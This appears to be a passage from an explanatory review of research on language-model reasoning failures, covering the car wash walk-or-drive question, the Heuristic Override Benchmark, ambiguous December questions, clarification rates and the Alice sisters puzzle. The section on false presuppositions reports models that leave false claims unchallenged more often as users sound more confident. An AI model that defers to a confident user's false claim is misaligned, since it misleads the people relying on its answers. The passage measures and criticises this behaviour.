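If models recommend walking because they assume the car is already at the car wash, telling them where it is should help. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Without background information, it recommended walking in 17 of 20 runs. When its instructions included a user profile saying the car was in the user's driveway, it recommended walking in all 20 runs, or in 17 of 20 when it reasoned first. Uncertainty about the car's location therefore doesn't explain this model's answers, though it may explain some of the human answers.

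### Moving the car wash farther away

Li and colleagues measured how models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car by changing the distance and watching how the models' preferences changed. Counting right answers doesn't show this. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: four sizes of Qwen3, the newer Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

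Li and colleagues wrote six versions of each question. For each version, they computed a score s, the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" as the next word after "Final:", so a positive score means "walk" was more likely. The models didn't write any text, so chance played no part in the score, and only the wording of the question could change it.

With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six versions. Their average scores ranged from +2.2, or odds of about 9 to 1, to +13.8, or about a million to 1. Larger models weren't consistently better. Among the Qwen3 models, the average was +13.8 for the 4B model, +4.7 for 8B, +12.0 for 14B and +5.9 for 32B.

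Two similar questions, about a gas station 50 meters away and a tire shop 80 meters away, gave much the same result. Across all three questions, these six models favored driving in only 9 of 108 cases. The tire question is disputable, though, because the user has a flat tire. Li and colleagues count driving as correct, but elsewhere in the paper they say a sensible answer should rule out driving on a flat tire. The car wash and gas station questions are therefore better examples.

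They then varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 values: 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 800 meters, and 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 kilometers. The right answer is always to drive, so the distance shouldn't matter. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee at the same distances. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a remote one, so the answer should change with distance.

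If the hidden constraint decided the answer, the coffee score would start above zero and fall with distance, while the car wash score would stay below zero in a flat line. If the constraint were only one consideration among others, the car wash line would have the same shape as the coffee line but lie lower:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number, the amount by which the constraint moves the score toward driving.

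The results looked like the second pattern in all seven models:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | First distance that favors driving for coffee | First distance that favors driving to the car wash | Average shift (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
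| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

The constraint has an effect. A shift of −2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, and a shift of −10.1 divides them by about 24,000. But at short distances, six of the models already favor walking so strongly that the shift doesn't change their answer to driving. Qwen3-32B switches to driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash, so it would still advise a user who lives one kilometer from the car wash to walk.

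Li and colleagues compared the shapes of the two lines using their correlation, which is 1 if the lines rise and fall in perfect proportion. For the car wash it was between 0.80 and 0.97. This rules out a flat line, but the shift could still vary with distance, because correlation doesn't measure how steep each line is. For Qwen3-8B, the car wash score is 8.8 below the coffee score at 10 meters but only 4.9 below it on average. So the constraint may slightly reduce the influence of distance as well as lower the whole line.

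The table also shows that GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to the coffee shop at every distance, even 100 kilometers. The model seems unlikely to give this advice in a conversation. OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, and reading off the next word after "Final:" skips that step. The scores therefore measure the model's immediate preference, which may differ from the advice it would give after reasoning.

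In a cruder experiment, Li and colleagues changed one phrase at a time. When they blanked out the distance, made it vague or replaced it with 100 kilometers, every model moved toward driving. Similar changes to the goal, such as replacing the car wash errand with buying a coffee, had smaller effects that didn't all go in the same direction. This fits the idea that distance influences the models' answers more than the purpose of the trip does. But they treat the result as only rough support, because 100 kilometers is an extreme replacement and the size of the difference depended heavily on which replacement they used.

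A constraint that only shifts the score can still produce the right answer if the shift is large enough. In one further test, the cue was the price of a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed, and in another it was the distance someone would have to carry a large purchase home. The scores again changed with the cue, but five of six models chose correctly at every price, and four of six at every distance.

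### Why GPT-OSS-120B favors driving

GPT-OSS-120B gave odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of driving to a car wash 100 meters away, and it favored driving at all 14 distances. Judging by the original question alone, it seems to understand the problem.

The coffee scores suggest instead that GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash question right mainly because it only slightly favors walking to begin with. The other six models strongly favored walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away, but GPT-OSS-120B scored only +0.9, so a modest push toward driving was enough to change its answer. Its average shift of −2.5 is close to those of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, which both got the car wash question wrong. Qwen3-4B had a shift four times as large but still got it wrong because it started at +26.7. Comparisons of size between models are only approximate, since some models give more extreme probabilities in general.

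Li and colleagues also point out that the model's car wash score falls as the distance grows, whereas it should stay the same at every distance if the model relied on the constraint. This part of the argument is weaker, because a person who knows that the car has to come along could still be more certain about driving 10 kilometers than 10 meters, since the long distance is a second reason to drive. The tire shop question doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-OSS-120B favored walking there at 10 and 50 meters, but a flat tire is itself a fair reason not to drive.

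The preference doesn't carry over to ordinary use. In Wunderlich's test, where GPT-OSS-120B had to answer and give reasons, it chose driving only once in ten runs. The distance was 50 meters, but the model's score in the other experiment was below zero at that distance too. The difference could come from the reasoning it wrote or from the wording of the question.

### Beyond the car wash

One question can't show how common the problem is, so Li and colleagues wrote 500 more and called the collection the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Each scenario combines a goal, a surface cue and a hidden constraint. The cues come from four families:

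- *Proximity*, such as "only 5 minutes away"
- *Efficiency*, such as "the quickest way"
- *Cost*, such as "the free option"
- *Semantic match*, where a place sounds right for the job, such as a gas station for someone who needs tires

The constraints come from five families. Of the 20 possible combinations of cue and constraint, 15 produced natural everyday situations. The core of the benchmark is 142 questions in which a hidden constraint applies. The other 358 include versions without the constraint, with a stronger or weaker cue, or with the constraint stated more or less openly, as well as 30 ordinary questions with no conflict.

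Fourteen models answered every question ten times in their own words, and another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. On the 142 core questions they were right 84.2% of the time on average, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The type of constraint made a large difference:

| Constraint | What stands in the way | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
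| Procedural | A step or a time window is missing | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The business doesn't offer the service | Tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| Capability | The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A precondition fails | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 91.1% of presence questions right, and Grok 4.2, which did slightly worse on scope. Llama 4 Scout got only 29.4% of presence questions right. Models in general are therefore much better at noticing that a sofa is too heavy to carry than that a car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps the words "sofa" and "carry" already suggest a difficulty, while nothing about a car and a car wash 50 meters apart does.

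These results also show how little can be learned about a model from one famous question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never chose driving in Wunderlich's ten runs, but they got 60.0% and 63.3% of the presence questions right. The immediate preferences that Li and colleagues measured after "Final:" were an even worse guide. GPT-OSS-120B had favored driving in 16 of 18 cases but got 31.7% of the presence questions right, while Qwen3.5-27B had favored walking in all 18 and got 78.3% right.

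On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. This agrees with the distance experiment, but the models didn't necessarily identify the constraint more often. In one scenario, the car wash is 50 meters away in the strong version and about two miles away in the weak one. Most people would drive two miles anyway, so a model could get the weak version right from the distance alone.

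Another flaw in this scenario is that its three versions don't say the user wants to wash a car. They give the distance to the car wash and ask whether to walk or drive. A reader would probably guess the purpose, but the user could also be going there to buy a gift card, and then walking would be right. If other scenarios have the same gap, the wording causes some of the errors on these versions.

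A model could also score well on the 142 core questions by always giving the cautious answer, as with the car wash question. The 141 questions without a constraint should reveal whether models do this, and accuracy on them was lower for 11 of the 14 models, at 73.9% on average. But Li and colleagues advise against reading much into that drop. The two versions of a question often differ in more than the constraint, and their lengths differ by about ten words on average. The grading model was also less reliable on the questions without a constraint. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with it on 87% and 75% of these answers, compared with 89% to 97% for the other types. HOB is still good evidence that the failure extends well beyond car washes and that presence questions are the worst affected. Li and colleagues later built CORE-100 from minimal pairs to measure selectivity.

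### What happens inside the model?

The distance experiment shows how the answer depends on the question but, as Li and colleagues say, not how the model computes it. At least two processes could produce the same shift toward driving. The model might work out that the car has to be at the car wash but give this too little weight. Or it might never work that out, and "car washed" might make "drive" somewhat more likely only because texts about cars often mention driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *salience bias* for the pull of prominent but irrelevant details. The term describes the pattern reasonably well, but it fits both processes.

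Jo made a first attempt to look inside Qwen3-8B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Jo fed some of these into an *activation oracle*, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations. At several points before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, Jo asked the oracle whether Qwen3-8B would say "walk" or "drive".

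Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that then recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that then recommended driving. It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code, so the results don't just reflect a general bias toward that word. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

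That would fit the distance experiment, in which Qwen3-8B favored walking before it had written anything. But the evidence is thin, as Jo acknowledges. Six runs is a small sample, and the oracle was unreliable. Even when the activations covered the start of the recommendation, the oracle answered "drive" in only three of the six runs that recommended driving. It was also sensitive to wording, identifying a "walk" recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when asked openly what the model would answer, but in 11 of 16 when the question named the two options.

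The comparison with recipes and computer code also doesn't show whether the oracle detected that the model was about to recommend walking, or only that the text was about a short trip. Activations from a question about a coffee shop 50 kilometers away would be a better comparison, because the topic would be the same but the likely answer would be "drive".

Even a reliable oracle would show only that the activations contain information about walking, not that this information produces the answer. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues propose such experiments on minimal pairs.

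## What do models do when a question has more than one reading?

The car wash question has one sensible answer, and many models miss it. Answers to other short questions are harder to judge because the wording allows several readings. A model can get every fact right and still give a bad answer because it picked a reading the user didn't intend.

### The December questions

The mammoth question comes from *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, whose author put several questions of this kind to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each question gave a month but no year, and GPT-4.1 had to reply with a single word or a name. These were its most likely answers, usually with a probability close to 100%:

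| Question | GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|
| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | Yes |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | Yes |
| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | Enslaved |
| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | Adolf Hitler |

Each answer is right for some year, but not for the latest December or June. According to the post, the same thing happens with any month, and with George Washington in place of Obama.

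The author admits picking the Germany question a little selectively, but it is the most revealing of the four. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% for 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model probably associated that date with 1941. Someone who had settled on a year, whether 1941 or 2024, would give the same answer for both days, so the date seems to have worked as a surface cue.

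In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the mammoth question as ambiguous and said the phrasing leaned toward a specific year. It then interpreted the question as asking whether mammoths had ever lived through the month of December, and answered yes. When the author challenged this reading, Gemini suggested another one, about the final December before mammoths died out. It never mentioned the obvious reading, last December.

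### Why do models answer this way?

One possible reason is that the models didn't know the date. The author used them without the background instructions that a chat service adds, which often include the date. The author got some of the strange answers from Claude without those instructions, but a commenter who tried Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website couldn't reproduce them.

But a model that isn't given the date still encodes an approximate one. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past form, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "will". The year at which the preference switches is the model's implied present. Across 13 models, it was on average within about ten months of the end of their training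 data. The mammoth question doesn't require the exact year anyway, since the last mammoths died about 4,000 years ago.

Supplying a date may also have less effect than one would expect. When van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models gave the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7% of cases. The researchers didn't test the December questions, so this is only weak evidence that a model can give the date correctly without using it everywhere.

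Other commenters on the LessWrong post blamed the format. A question with no context and a one-word limit looks like something from a history exam, where "Adolf Hitler" is a good guess. Training may reward such guesses too, because many tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The author replied that this explains why models guess, but not why GPT-4.1 usually guessed differently from a person when the older GPT-4o usually didn't. The one-word limit can't fully explain the answers either. When allowed a full sentence, GPT-4.1 wrote that Black people in Alabama faced discrimination "in June, during the era of segregation", which implies that June was different from other months.

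A follow-up post on the same forum offers a different explanation. Its author asked ChatGPT about other extinct animals, including Steller's sea cows, Neanderthals and steppe bison, and ChatGPT correctly said no each time. Confusion about time should have affected those answers too, so the author looked for something specific to mammoths. A small population survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, long after the rest had died out, and this discovery led to many articles about mammoths being "still alive" later than people had thought. On this theory, ChatGPT repeats the association most common in its training text. When the author asked about "mainland mammoths", ChatGPT changed its answer to no.

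Changing only the animal is a good idea, but it's unclear how well the comparison was controlled. The post describes the questions about other animals as being about "last December". If those questions included the word "last", they weren't ambiguous, and the correct answers show little. The switch to "mainland mammoths" is better evidence. Wrangel Island can't explain the answers about Obama or Alabama, though a broader version of the theory might. Most text about the status of Black people in Alabama is about the past, and a model may favor whichever period people write about most.

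Both posts are informal and cover a handful of questions, and they disagree about newer models. The first found that GPT-5, with reasoning at its lowest setting, gave the human answer even less often than GPT-4.1 but was much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?" In the second, GPT-5 correctly answered all but one of the questions that GPT-4 had failed up to that point, but that test used the ChatGPT website, where the model may have been given the date and more room to reason. Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest on models released in 2026.

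### Can models tell that a question is ambiguous?

Gemini noticed an ambiguity and then answered with a flat yes. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured how often models do this. They sorted ambiguous questions into six main types:

| Type | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | Who was the president? |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | Who is Ben Stone? |
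| Version | Which edition or remake | Who played Annie? |
| Scope | How broad or detailed the answer should be | Where did fighting happen in WWI? |
| Semantic | The meaning of the words | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? |
| Locale | The country or region | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? |

The December questions belong to the first type.

Su and Cardie took 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA collection by Min and colleagues, whose annotators had labeled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models first answered the questions. In a separate task, they read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question was ambiguous. The "difference" column below subtracts the second column from the first, so a model that labeled questions at random would score about zero:

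| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Difference (points) | Ambiguous questions where it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 4.7 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 11.1 | 0.5% |
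| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 19.8 | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% |

The last column shows that every model asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of the ambiguous questions, which supports the second half of the paper's title. Outright refusals were even rarer. The few requests for clarification were also poorly targeted, and Claude Haiku made them slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

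Most models recognized a majority of the ambiguous questions, but they also called a large share of the clear ones ambiguous, so their judgments are a weak guide to which questions need clarifying. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two groups apart. Some of these apparent errors may come from the annotations, since a question that an annotator thought clear can have a second reading. But AmbigQA also includes rewritten questions, each meant to have exactly one reading, and GPT-4.1 called 52% of those ambiguous as well.

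The low rates of asking also need some qualification, because Su and Cardie had asked the models to answer, which discourages a question in return. GPT-5 nano, the model that classified the replies, was also inconsistent. It labeled GPT-4.1 as having answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and almost never having asked or refused, yet it counted only 91.7% of the replies as plain answers, so the rates could be several points off. The models tested are also older. The paper calls the two Claude models version 3.5 in most places and 4.5 in one table.

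When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, their average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but they asked for clarification even less often. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without using them to look for other readings.

Their results on detecting ambiguity are more mixed than this suggests. When given the passages, nine of the ten models got better at separating the ambiguous questions from the clear ones. Claude Sonnet's difference grew from 24.4 to 34.4 points. But nine of the ten got worse at separating the ambiguous questions from their rewritten versions, and GPT-4o's difference there shrank from 14.9 to 8.5 points. Passages that mention three films of *Annie* might make even a question about the 1982 film look ambiguous. The comparison with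 the rewrites is stricter because both versions have the same topic, and it supports Su and Cardie's suspicion.

Ellinger and Groh tested how models answer "Why can it fly?" when "it" could be either an owl or a helicopter. They accepted a reply that asked which was meant, covered both, or *hedged*, meaning that it acknowledged the uncertainty but still offered an answer. GPT-4o gave an acceptable reply in 81% of the English cases, while GPT-4o mini did so in fewer than 13%. So at least some models can handle an ambiguity when both candidates are easy to see.

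The models often lost that ability when the user asked for simple language. They then gave a definite answer about 97% of the time, and the best model's average share of acceptable replies across five languages fell from 70% to 38%. The request had nothing to do with the subjects of the questions, but it seems to have discouraged the models from mentioning doubt. The one-word limit in the December questions may have the same effect.

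### How people answer unclear questions

People don't always ask for clarification when a question is unclear. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) studies 500 questions from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions. It calls a question *poorly posed* if people who think about what the asker wants still can't settle on a main reading. One person asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. Someone explained chiropractors' training and title, and the asker replied that the question was really about whether chiropractors can prescribe medicine.

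To measure this, two models listed possible readings of each question, and a third checked which ones every Reddit comment addressed. From the comments and their upvotes, the researchers estimated a share p for each reading and computed the *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is low if nearly all the support goes to one reading and high if the support is spread evenly across several. With four equally supported readings, entropy is 2 bits. If one reading has 97% of the support and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

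Srikanth and colleagues then had 12 models from 2024 answer the same questions in at most five sentences. On average, a person's comment addressed 44% of the listed readings, and a model's answer addressed 77%. People tended to pick one reading, answer it, and let the asker correct them, while models covered most of them at once. Even when people agreed on a reading, models often spread their answers across several readings or settled on a different one. For "Why can't I get drunk?", most people assumed the asker was drinking without feeling the effects, while the models mentioned the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

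This seems to contradict Su and Cardie, whose models nearly always just answered, but the tasks were different. "Who played Annie?" can be answered with a name, while an open question about chiropractors usually needs a paragraph, which has room for several readings. The models did little in either case to find out which reading the user meant.

The gap between 44% and 77% probably overstates the difference between people and models. Models wrote the list of readings, and one of them, GPT-4o, was also tested, so the list may favor points that models tend to make. A Reddit commenter can also address one reading and leave the rest to others. The entropy figures have a separate problem, because the researchers turned the support for each reading into a share of the total with a formula called softmax, which exaggerates differences in upvotes. If two readings have support of 10 and 5, the first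 gets more than 99% of the total.

Another study found that models were less likely than people to commit to an order of events. De Santis and colleagues took sentences that described or implied several events and asked which came first. On one set of sentences, models chose "no clear relation" for 33.3% of the pairs, compared with 6.7% for people. On the other set, the figures were 34.8% for models and zero for people. People much more often worked out the order from how such events usually go.

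The method explains part of this gap. The researchers showed the models each pair in both orders and recorded "no clear relation" if the two answers conflicted, so some of the apparent caution was inconsistency. Still, both studies fit the December questions, where a person would fill in the missing time almost without thinking.

### False presuppositions

Sometimes every available reading takes something untrue for granted. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested how models respond to this with about 13,000 claims, many of them false, on health, science and general knowledge. For each claim, they used five questions or requests that took it for granted more and more strongly. The Great Sphinx, for example, is on the west side of the Nile, not the east. The table shows how often three models, with reasoning on, failed to dispute a false claim:

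| How the user puts it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Has heard that it is, and wants to know more | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Calls it widely accepted, and asks for evidence | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 41% | 37% | 70% |

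When they reasoned first, the six models in the study left an average of 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged across all five levels. The first level is a neutral question with no presupposition, and the models already failed on 15% to 21% of those, so lack of knowledge explains a fair part of the total. Most of the claims were harder than typical questions because they came from a game in which players try to write statements that fool other people. The study also counted noncommittal replies as failures. A model that writes the demanded report may have the information to recognize the claim as false, which is a different problem from failing to detect it.

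The steady rise down the table is harder to explain away, because the claims are the same at every level. When the user sounded more confident, models were more likely to agree with a claim, whether or not it was true. On true claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 80% at the first level to 91% at the last.

Asking a model directly whether a question is sound doesn't help much. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false presupposition. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84. For a randomly chosen pair of one sound and one faulty question, the chance that a model gave the faulty one the lower score ranged from 43% to 67% across the five models. Guessing would achieve 50%. Most models flagged too many questions as ambiguous but too few as faulty.

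It's easy to push models too far in the other direction, so that they reject true presuppositions as well as false ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) had models check presuppositions one at a time, separately from the questions that contained them. Qwen2.5-7B, given no reference material, rejected 96% of the false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 16% of the true ones. The same model had approved of nearly every question on Reddit. The topics were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the model couldn't reliably tell true from false in either test.

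Whether such checking is worthwhile depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions people had asked chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13. On simple facts about people and things, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the better checkers, rejected 92% of false presuppositions and accepted 74% of true ones. At those rates, among 100 typical questions, it would catch 12 of the 13 faulty ones and wrongly object to about 23 of the 87 sound ones, or nearly two mistaken corrections for every useful one.

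When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this 13% rate, letting a model answer the question worked better overall than any method designed to catch false presuppositions. That conclusion treats needless and missed corrections as equally bad, but missing a patient's dangerous misconception about cancer could be more serious than the nuisance of a needless correction. The researchers note that false presuppositions may be more common in medicine and law, where many users know little about the subject.

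### Is the wording or the model at fault?

People who blame the wording point out that viral questions are designed to draw wrong answers. The questions leave out something that a real conversation would supply, and only one way of filling the gap is counted as correct. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, questions the point of tricking a model into an unwanted answer: "You can make a person do that." Indeed, more than a quarter of the people surveyed on the car wash question chose walking.

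People use the verb, the topic and the situation to decide which year a month refers to, so it isn't always the latest one. One commenter on the LessWrong post read its title and took "December" to mean December 2016, just before Obama left office. Another pointed out that "Who attacked America on September 11th?" is about 2001, and that "What are we doing in January?" is about next January. Nobody has surveyed people on the December questions, so the claim that nearly all of them think of last December is plausible but untested.

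The opposing view is that choosing the right year is part of understanding a question, and that a chatbot that needs complete wording misses much of what makes language useful. A commenter on the same post imagined learning about a made-up kingdom, with its own 14-month calendar, from newspaper cuttings. Asked who was king in the month of "nontis", the commenter would make plenty of mistakes but would know that the question meant the most recent nontis. On this view, the convention doesn't depend on knowing particular facts, so a model that knows far more than any person should be able to follow it.

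I̲t helps to ask whether a real person could plausibly have meant the reading that the model chose.

The wording is at fault in "How many universities are located in Cambridge?", an example from Srikanth and colleagues, because Cambridge could mean the English or the American city. The Obama question is harder to judge, since "yes" is right for December 2016, which at least one reader had in mind. For the mammoth question, the model is mainly at fault, because the answer is no for every December that anyone would plausibly ask about. Gemini's reading of that question is as odd as taking "Was the shop open on Monday?" to ask whether the shop has ever opened on a Monday.

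### Should a model ask, guess or state its assumption?

Many people think a model should ask when it isn't sure. Chris Hay, also at IBM, was unconvinced by this solution to the car wash problem: "That would get annoying really quickly." Danilevsky sees a constant tension, because people get angry if a model jumps to conclusions but would "go crazy" if it always asked what they meant.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) suggests that a model should ask a clarifying question only if the reply would change what it does next, because every question takes the user time and effort. If someone walks into a room full of jackets and asks what size "that jacket" is, the natural reply is to ask which one, but there is no need to ask if all the jackets are the same size.

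A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that a model's best guess at the meaning is right with probability p, that a wrong guess costs the user L, and that answering a clarifying question costs c. Asking is better than guessing if

(1 − p) × L > c

If a user wants a hotel in Cambridge and the model is 80% sure that they mean Cambridge in England, a wrong booking could easily cause a hundred times as much trouble as a quick question. The expected trouble from guessing is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 times that of asking, so the model should ask. If the user only wants to know how many universities Cambridge has, a wrong guess might cause three times as much trouble as a question. The expected trouble from guessing is then only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times that of asking, so guessing is better.

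Answering and stating the assumption is often better than either option. "In Cambridge, England, there are two" takes a few extra words, and a user who meant Massachusetts will notice at once. This works badly when a mistake is hard to undo, as with a booking, or when the assumption is strange. GPT-4.1's sentence about Alabama mentioned the era of segregation, but a reader could still wonder how June was relevant.

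A one-word limit rules out most of these options. The LessWrong poster agrees with a commenter that the best reply is a clever single word, such as GPT-5's "Year?" That's reasonable for the Obama question, where the year matters. For the mammoth question, asking for the year wouldn't help, and "No" is better.

The calculation also assumes that a model can judge how likely its guess is to be right, and Su and Cardie's results give reason to doubt this. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would interrupt users on about half of the clear questions. Poor judgment does less harm when the model states an assumption instead, because an unnecessary "in England" barely slows the reader.

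## How much can wording alone change the answer?

One way to find out whether the wording or the model is at fault is to change the wording and see whether the answer changes as it should. Here are three ways to change the car wash question, which originally had the answer "drive":

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that keeps the meaning | "My car is dirty and there's a car wash 50 meters away. Do I drive or walk?" | Still "drive" |
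| Small edit that changes the correct answer, as in a minimal pair | "I want to buy a gift card at the car wash, which is 50 meters away." | Now "walk" |
| Different answer format | "Reply with one word." | Still "drive", without the explanation |

A new format can justifiably change the reply to an ambiguous question, since a one-word limit, for example, leaves no room to state an assumption. A harmless-looking rewording can also change the meaning, as it did with "sped up the most" and "picked up speed fastest". So it's worth checking that two versions mean the same thing before calling a model inconsistent.

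Repeated runs also matter because most models generate text partly at random. If a model recommends driving in seven of ten runs with one wording and five of ten with another, the difference may be due to chance alone.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built a test around one short problem. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, however many brothers there are. This assumes that all the children have the same parents.

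The wording never mentions that Alice should be counted, and the 6 is a tempting surface cue. The main test used four versions:

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Which come first in the problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Brothers | 2 |

These change the numbers and the answer, so they aren't strictly rewordings. But the same reasoning solves all four, and none is harder than the others, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on each.

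A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right nearly every time on version 4 of the problem and almost never on version 3, with 60 trials of each. Its average of 48% doesn't show how much its accuracy depended on the numbers in the problem. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and their accuracy also varied widely between versions. Most of the other models averaged well below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

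To find out what was going wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence, with various numbers, and asked easier questions about the same family:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. Those models could therefore read the numbers, add them, follow simple family relationships and work out from "she" that Alice is a girl. The question about the number of girls is the best comparison because in versions 2 and 3 it has the same opening sentence and answer as the original problem.

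None of these easier questions requires the reader to count Alice among her brother's sisters. That step may have been hard for the models, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 managed it with one set of numbers and failed with another.

The cause of the swings is also uncertain because the versions differ in more than their numbers. Versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, and in version 3 Alice has only one brother. Four versions aren't enough to separate these effects, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

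They published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, got nearly everything right on the four versions, and on a copy with Bob in Alice's place. It then did badly on a new variant. Alice and Bob are brother and sister, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (She has 7, including Bob.)

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem leaked into Claude's training data, but this is speculative because only a few weeks separated the two releases. They did show that training on a puzzle can have this effect. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the new variant.

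Reasoning models did better, though not all of them did well. When the problem was about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a standard set of much harder mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% on the friends problem and two harder versions of it, and their scores varied only slightly. These three models date from 2024 or January 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

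### Familiar problems with one condition changed

The same method solves every version of the Alice problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests edits that require a different method. For its benchmark, RoR-Bench, annotators collected children's puzzles and brain teasers, then changed as few words as possible so that the usual solution would no longer work. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text questions and 57 pairs of questions about images, all in Chinese.

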